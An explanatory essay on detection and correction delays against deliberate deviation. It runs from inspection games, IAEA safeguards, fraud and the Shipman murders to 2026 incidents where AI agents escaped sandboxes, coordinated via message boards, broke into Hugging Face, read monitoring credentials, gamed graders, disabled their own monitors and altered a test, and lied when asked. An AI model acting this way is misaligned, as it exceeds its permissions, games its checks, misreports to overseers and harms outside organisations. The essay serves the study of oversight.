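Inspections are hard to keep up. Suppose each one costs the hospital $100 and finding a theft saves it $2,000. If nobody steals, every inspection looks like a waste of $100, so the inspector is tempted to stop. Once she stops, the worker has a reason to steal again. If each responds to the other, the only stable outcome is that she inspects in 5% of weeks and the worker steals in 5%. At those rates, neither can do better by changing, and theft and inspection together cost the hospital an average of $100 a week. If the hospital instead commits to inspecting in 6% of weeks, whatever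 it finds, the worker has no reason to steal and inspections cost an average of $6 a week.

An inspection rate that deters small thefts may not deter a large one. If the worker could take $50,000 at once and faced the same penalty, the inspector would have to check in 84% of weeks. If each inspection had only a 50% chance of finding a theft, she would have to check in 10% of weeks instead of 5% to deter the $500 theft.

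The chance of an inspection has to stay the same every week, including the week right after an inspection. Under the common compromise of one surprise visit per quarter, a worker who has just been inspected knows that no other visit will come until the next quarter.

In ACFE's data, the median fraud lasted eight months in organisations with surprise audits and 16 months in those without. Frauds were also shorter where staff had to rotate jobs or take holidays (eight months compared with 12), perhaps because a fraud that needs constant covering up is discovered when someone else does the job for two weeks. However, organisations with surprise audits are more likely to be large and to have other controls, so the audits may explain only part of the difference.

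### Nuclear material and the time to build a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, offers the clearest example of setting a detection deadline against a deliberate adversary. It estimates how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, then bases its inspection schedule on that estimate.

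The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the detection goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
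| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

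The goals only roughly match the conversion times. If a country took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection, it could have the bomb parts ready about three weeks before the next one. The conversion times are cautious, though, because they apply to a country that has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. The IAEA also carries out random inspections at short notice in some countries, which makes it harder to choose a safe moment to take material.

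These goals don't apply everywhere. The 2001 edition allowed longer delays where the IAEA had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Since 2014, the agency has based new inspection plans on each country's circumstances, including its technical capabilities and how well it cooperates.

A country could also take the material slowly. Removing 8 kilograms of plutonium at once is an "abrupt" diversion, while removing about 700 grams a month for a year is a "protracted" one. A protracted diversion is harder to distinguish from errors in measuring the stock, just as a CUSUM chart takes longer to detect a small shift. In 2001, the IAEA planned its sampling of nuclear material for a detection probability of either 90% or 20%, depending on the case, and usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

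The IAEA assumes that a country diverting nuclear material would try to hide it. The country might falsify records, replace fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during inspections. A hospital could make a similar list of ways a poisoner might get round its checks.

But these goals cover only the detection delay. Inspectors can report missing plutonium but can't take it back, and governments then have to agree on a response. If agreeing takes longer than finishing the bomb, even detection on the first day is too late.

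### How long fraud lasts and who notices it

The median fraud in ACFE's cases lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third ended within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years. This is close to what would happen if every fraud had about a 6% chance of being discovered each month, however long it had been running. At that rate, only about 3% would last more than five years, so some frauds are evidently harder to find than others.

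The true delays are probably longer, because the data include only frauds that were discovered. ACFE also asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had recently worked on, so the sample isn't typical of all workplace fraud.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, who see things that aren't in the accounts, and about a third came from customers and suppliers. The most common warning sign was that the fraudster lived beyond their means, which investigators reported in 39% of cases.

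An organisation can therefore shorten the detection delay by making it easy to report suspicions. Frauds lasted a median of 12 months in organisations with a hotline and 17 months in those without. Only 24% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones.

### Harold Shipman's patients

Harold Shipman was a family doctor near Manchester who murdered patients, mostly elderly women, with injections of the painkiller diamorphine. A public inquiry later found that he had killed 215 people between 1975 and 1998.

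Several of the protections against Shipman relied on his honesty. He signed death certificates himself and altered medical records to make the deaths look natural. Cremations also required a form signed by a second doctor, but these doctors largely relied on Shipman's account. In March 1998, a doctor from a neighbouring practice reported that Shipman's patients were dying unusually often. The police investigated, found nothing and closed the case, and he killed three more people. He was stopped that September, after the last victim's daughter became suspicious of a forged will.

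Nobody had been monitoring his death rate. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, went back over the deaths of his patients aged 65 and over to see when a statistical test would have raised an alarm. The test, a relative of CUSUM, compares actual deaths with the number expected for similar patients. It would have signalled in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison patients. An alarm in 1985 would have come 13 years before his arrest and before most of his known victims died. An alarm in 1997 would have saved far fewer people.

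An alarm alone would not have stopped Shipman. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, a paper in *The Lancet* that also uses him as a case study, recommends charts that separate ordinary variation from variation with a special cause. But nobody can tell from a chart whether that cause is murder, bad treatment or a nursing home full of very frail patients. Suppose one doctor in 10,000 is a killer, and a chart flags every killer and 1% of the others. It will flag about 100 innocent doctors for each guilty one. The first response should therefore be a confidential review of the records. That adds to the correction delay, so the reviewers have to work quickly.

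The analysis also used data from a doctor who didn't know that anyone would chart his patients' deaths. Suppose a practice expects ten deaths a year and the test is designed to detect a doubling of that rate. Each death adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to a running total, and each expected death subtracts 1. With 20 deaths a year, the total rises by 3.9 a year and reaches an alarm threshold of 4.6 in a little over a year. With 16 deaths a year, it takes about four years. With 14, the total tends to fall, so the test may never raise an alarm even though four more people than expected die every year.

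A doctor who knew the settings could stay below that level, or move to a new practice before the total reached the threshold. A health service can make this harder by keeping the threshold secret, combining a doctor's records across practices and running a second chart for smaller increases. It could also check evidence that is harder to disguise, such as how much diamorphine a doctor obtains. Monitoring may still be worthwhile if the killer adapts, because fewer patients die if the killer has to kill less often to avoid detection.

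### When protection against malice causes harm

Protection against malice often makes it harder to act quickly. Suppose a hospital ward requires two nurses to open a drug cabinet together, and it needs the drug in 1,000 emergencies a year. If waiting for the second nurse seriously harms one patient in 5,000, the rule harms someone every five years. If it prevents only one poisoning in a century, it does far more harm than good, but people will attribute the deaths it causes to the emergencies.

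The ward could let a nurse open the cabinet alone in an emergency, sound an alert when it opens, and review each case the same day. This replaces prevention with fast detection. It works well against theft, since a nurse who keeps inventing emergencies will soon stand out, but it may come too late to save a poisoner's first victim.

Armed forces face the same trade-off with nuclear missiles. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) notes that the United States could make its land-based missiles safer by keeping on the physical locks it uses during maintenance. But crews would then have to remove the locks at every silo before a launch, and the missiles are meant to be always ready. The US instead aims the missiles at the ocean in peacetime. This reduces the harm from an accidental launch but does little against a deliberate one, since operators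 can change the target quickly.

Suspicion can also discourage reports. If a hospital calls the police about every missing vial, a nurse who has dropped one may change the record instead of admitting it. When many nurses do this, a thief's false records no longer stand out. Just culture therefore also helps to catch thieves. But a thief can exploit it by reporting each stolen vial as broken. The hospital can limit this by asking for the broken glass, or by counting how many vials each nurse reports.

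## How long have AI developers taken to notice and stop their own systems' deviations?

AI developers have taken from minutes to months to notice and stop their own systems' deviations. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the tests 54 days after its staff first saw agents using the internet without permission. Much of that delay came after detection, because the people who saw the early warnings did not stop the work.

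### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents left each other messages in an internal service that supplies software, got onto the internet, and searched other companies' systems for help with the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

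The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and a summary OpenAI published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training use the internet without permission and exchange messages | An internal team sees both, but training continues |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
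| 5 July | An alert follows the crash of the internal service | Responders find that agents had taken control of the service, and they rebuild it |
| 7 July | | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is affected |
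| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool raises an alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Staff investigate, and begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and announces its involvement on 21 July |

### Seen but not stopped

The tests stopped 54 days after the first sighting, 22 days after the alert of 27 June and 8 days after the break-in began. The first two delays arose mostly because warnings didn't lead to a stop, and the third because OpenAI hadn't noticed the break-in.

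In late May, a team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access at about the time they happened. But on 5 July, 40 days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped, because the company already had the information.

On 27 June, responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages and using the internal service to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff thought the test could continue. Since the test asked agents to exploit software, suspicious activity may have looked like part of the exercise. On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. Staff on 27 June had about sixty times that long, since the break-in was still 14 days away.

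On 5 July, staff quickly took the service offline, and they had a rebuilt one running by early the next morning. The rebuild closed the route that the agents had used but did not change the model, and agents were back on the internet within two days. An accidental fault would probably not have led to a second route so quickly.

The delay had also changed the model, because a model is rewarded during training for solving tasks and tends to repeat whatever earned the reward, including undetected cheating. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that the model's probing of its surroundings and its more serious unauthorised messages had both increased as training went on. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board, but on 8 July agents that had trained while the old board existed found a new way to leave messages.

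OpenAI then missed the deviation for 11 days. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, but it did not run them on these tests. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Even the alert of 19 July was about OpenAI's own network. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it made the connection the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it already had.

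In the hours between the alert and the stop on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The correction continued after the tests stopped. OpenAI blocked the test completely on 20 July, had shut down its work with related models by 23 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

### An hour from warning to pause

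OpenAI has since set response-time targets. When a chain-of-thought monitor flags worrying behaviour, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

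The two targets together allow about an hour. If OpenAI had met them on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

The new default may matter more than the time limit. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, responders need a reason to let it continue. Tracing the alert to a hacking test would not be enough, since the alert was accurate. But this depends on the system rating the alert as serious.

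AI News describes an earlier OpenAI system that monitored the company's internal coding agents and rated each session within 30 minutes of its end, so a session that lasted three days could go unrated for three days. OpenAI's new 30-minute target runs from the moment a monitor flags something, and the company now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools.

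OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgement about its own monitoring in hindsight, when its researchers knew what they were looking for and had adjusted the monitors in their retrospective review to catch more of this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted after an incident ought to catch that incident, just as the train simulator's risk model reproduced the collisions it had been fitted to. The claim also doesn't cover how many harmless runs would set off the same alarm. Responders who get many false pages may start dismissing them, as users do with an agent's permission prompts.

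A warning a day in advance would have been useful. The first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal credentials came three minutes after the last step of preparation, so a monitor that reacted only to the theft would have been too late to prevent it. The agents then took most of a day to get from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines, so pausing them within an hour of the theft would still have prevented much of the damage.

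OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but accepted slightly more blame in the summary by writing that they "should have".

On 20 September, an agent in training got around the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The new system's monitor detected this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If the pause rule applied to this alert, OpenAI missed its target by more than an hour and a half. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after the person began the review, so a faster monitor would have saved at most about 15 minutes.

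OpenAI also found earlier cases of the same kind that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. Reviewers had sometimes assumed that an agent that failed to get the information it was looking for had not reached an outside service, but an agent can reach one and find nothing useful. OpenAI revised its procedures and added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to stop this kind of access.

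### Other incidents

Two ordinary faults from 2025 are useful comparisons because neither involved an agent trying to evade controls. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It recognised the problem within two days, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Here, too, some people had noticed a problem earlier. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its tests and trial users' reactions looked good.

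The second case took longer. In August 2025, three separate bugs made the answers of Anthropic's model Claude worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first bug began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of requests to one version of the model. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of that version's requests. Complaints about the problems were at first hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. This fits change-detection theory, in which small deviations take much longer to find than large ones.

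Most of the cases from 2026 involve agents:

- In March, an agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without its user's approval. An employee followed the advice and exposed company and user data to unauthorised colleagues for about two hours, The Information reported.
- In Anthropic's security tests, its models breached three real organisations. The breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July and said it had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported this on 10 August).
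- For about two months, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board, and agents made more than 15,000 edits there, as Fortune (2026) reports. Independent researchers made this public.
- On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public drug spending got into an Australian Medicare portal without authorisation and opened some private files. Australian authorities said it had not reached any individual's personal data.
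- In October, agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon tried to break into the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, was running the test. It had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Epoch AI noticed the suspicious traffic but has not confirmed which model was behind it.

The table also includes two October cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring.

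| Deviation | Began | Noticed | Stopped or fixed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters users | 25 April 2025 | 27 April | 28–29 April | 29 April |
| Three bugs in Claude | 5 August 2025 | Late August | Early to mid-September | 17 September |
| Meta agent's advice exposes data | March 2026 | Within about two hours | Within about two hours | March, by the press |
| Anthropic's test breaches | April 2026 | By July | Tests stopped by early August | 30 July |
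| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Mid-May 2026 | Weeks before disclosure | After about two months | Early September, by outsiders |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | Found only in a later review | Government told on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 19–20 July | From 19 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI agent contacts a chatbot | 20 September 2026 | After 15 minutes | After about 2.5 hours | Late September |
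| OpenAI agents weaken monitoring | 3 and 6 October 2026 | The same day | New automatic block by 20 October | 20 October |
| Gemini agents attack Epoch AI | 20 October 2026 | During the attack, by Epoch AI | Tests suspended on 2 November | November |

Detection seems to have become much faster, from 54 days in the Medicare case to 15 minutes in September. Some of that improvement is probably real, since OpenAI added monitoring between the two cases. But recent cases can only appear in such a table if somebody found them quickly. A deviation that began on 6 October and took 54 days to find would remain unknown until 29 November.

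The table may also be missing many older cases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and is reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, which it expects to take months (Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Any serious case found in these reviews will have gone unnoticed for months, so the typical detection delay is probably longer than the table suggests.

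Disclosure adds a further delay, and owners of affected systems can't check for damage until they know something happened. In the Medicare case, 30 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and its message to the Australian government. For the German wiki, Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as explaining that it had considered the case similar to others it had already described. OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

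OpenAI published the first reports under a new disclosure framework in mid-September. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates of 25 May, 9 July and 9 August for some of the six incidents, so OpenAI published the earliest of these almost four months after discovering it. OpenAI now says it will publish reports sooner, even before it has fully fixed the behaviour.

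The law does little to shorten this delay for unreleased models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty starts when a model goes on the market. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack never went on the market.

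### Were the agents malicious?

Malice, as defined earlier, includes deviations chosen to gain an illicit advantage as well as those meant to cause harm. The first description fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face better than the second.

The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents therefore deviated mostly on tasks they couldn't solve by permitted means. Many already had the answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

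The agents looked for gaps in the network controls, and some tried to alter their own outputs or message records to fool the automatic grader. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued with it. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. The Next Web reported that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident independently, also found that the agents evaded automated checks but put less effort into avoiding people.

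Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers of protection underestimates the risk from an agent that keeps trying to get through, even if it has no wish to harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sandbox has two layers and a random action has one chance in 1,000 of getting through each. An accidental error has to get through both at once, which happens once in a million errors on average. An agent that keeps trying can find a gap in the first layer, remember it and then search the second, which takes only about 2,000 attempts on average. If it posts both gaps on a message board, other agents can use them without searching, and one discovery becomes a common-cause failure for every sandbox of the same design.

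Similar behaviour has appeared outside hacking tests. OpenAI described a model that, during long tasks, learned what the system approving its actions failed to catch. Each step looked acceptable, but together the steps got around a security scanner, and the model wrote openly that this was their purpose. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* explains that the agents probing US government websites were often answering ordinary research questions and tried less acceptable methods when the usual ones failed.

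The October cases are harder to classify because the agents weakened the monitoring itself. In the first, a researcher had told an agent not to send messages, to prevent a leak. The agent took this to cover the monitor's warnings and switched them off, although the monitor kept recording. In the second, an agent moving a program to a new codebase removed the program's monitoring and changed a test to confirm that the monitoring was absent. Another agent had warned it not to disable the monitor even temporarily, and the agent that was warned gave a false answer when asked later. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) describes both cases.

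Neither case received the highest severity rating, so neither triggered an automatic stop. OpenAI has since extended its automatic review to block attempts to disable monitoring, and is building a system to end any job that runs without required monitoring. Both measures would be useful whatever the agents' motive, because if an agent disables an alert, that alert can't start a 30-minute countdown.

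The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't know whether these agents followed instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. OpenAI has raised "benign" over-persistence as one possibility, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The false answer in the second case makes a simple misunderstanding a less convincing explanation, but one false answer is weak evidence of a general tendency to deceive.

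In a case disclosed on 18 November, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Most managers would suspect theft if an employee did this. OpenAI is not certain of the cause, but thinks it may be a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in text that an agent reads (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*).

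Telling many AI agents to stay within bounds works much better than it would with a human poisoner. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software setup from its public products cut attacks on outside infrastructure during the hacking test by a factor of more than 100. Some agents also read the message board and refused to take part. But the October agent ignored an explicit warning, so instructions can't be the only protection.

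These agents are therefore closest to people who knowingly break a rule to get a job done, though the agents search for gaps much more persistently than most people would. Developers can reasonably treat the cause like an error, by removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents that stop and report a problem. When estimating how well the protections will hold, developers should assume an opponent who looks for the weakest point.

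### The case for ordinary failures

One could argue that the agents' search for gaps had little to do with the delays. The agents did not hide the first signals from OpenAI. A team saw them in late May, responders investigated them in June, and the agents' activity crashed a service in July. Many tests shared the same credentials, the existing chain-of-thought monitors were not running, and nobody had clearly decided which behaviour required a stop. A faulty script that kept connecting to the internet might have gone uncorrected for just as long. Anthropic took about three weeks to start investigating its bugs, even though no agent was looking for gaps.

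OpenAI's own account supports much of this. The company says weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and it has promised clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. Both the problem and the remedy are familiar in hospitals and airlines.

On the available evidence, ordinary failures explain most of the 54 days, but not why the repair of 5 July lasted only until 8 July. Unlike a repaired drug pump, the agents could look for a way around the repair, and they found a new route to the internet almost as soon as the tests resumed. Better escalation would have stopped the tests in time in this case, but a developer that restarts the same model after a repair also has to expect it to look for another route.

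The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more pessimistic. According to Hindustan Times, he calls the incident a significant loss of control because agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI had not lost control completely, since it could still stop the tests within hours once it decided to. But by then the agents had held administrator access and read credentials for the monitoring tool. With a few more days, they might have been able to interfere with the alert that finally led to the stop.
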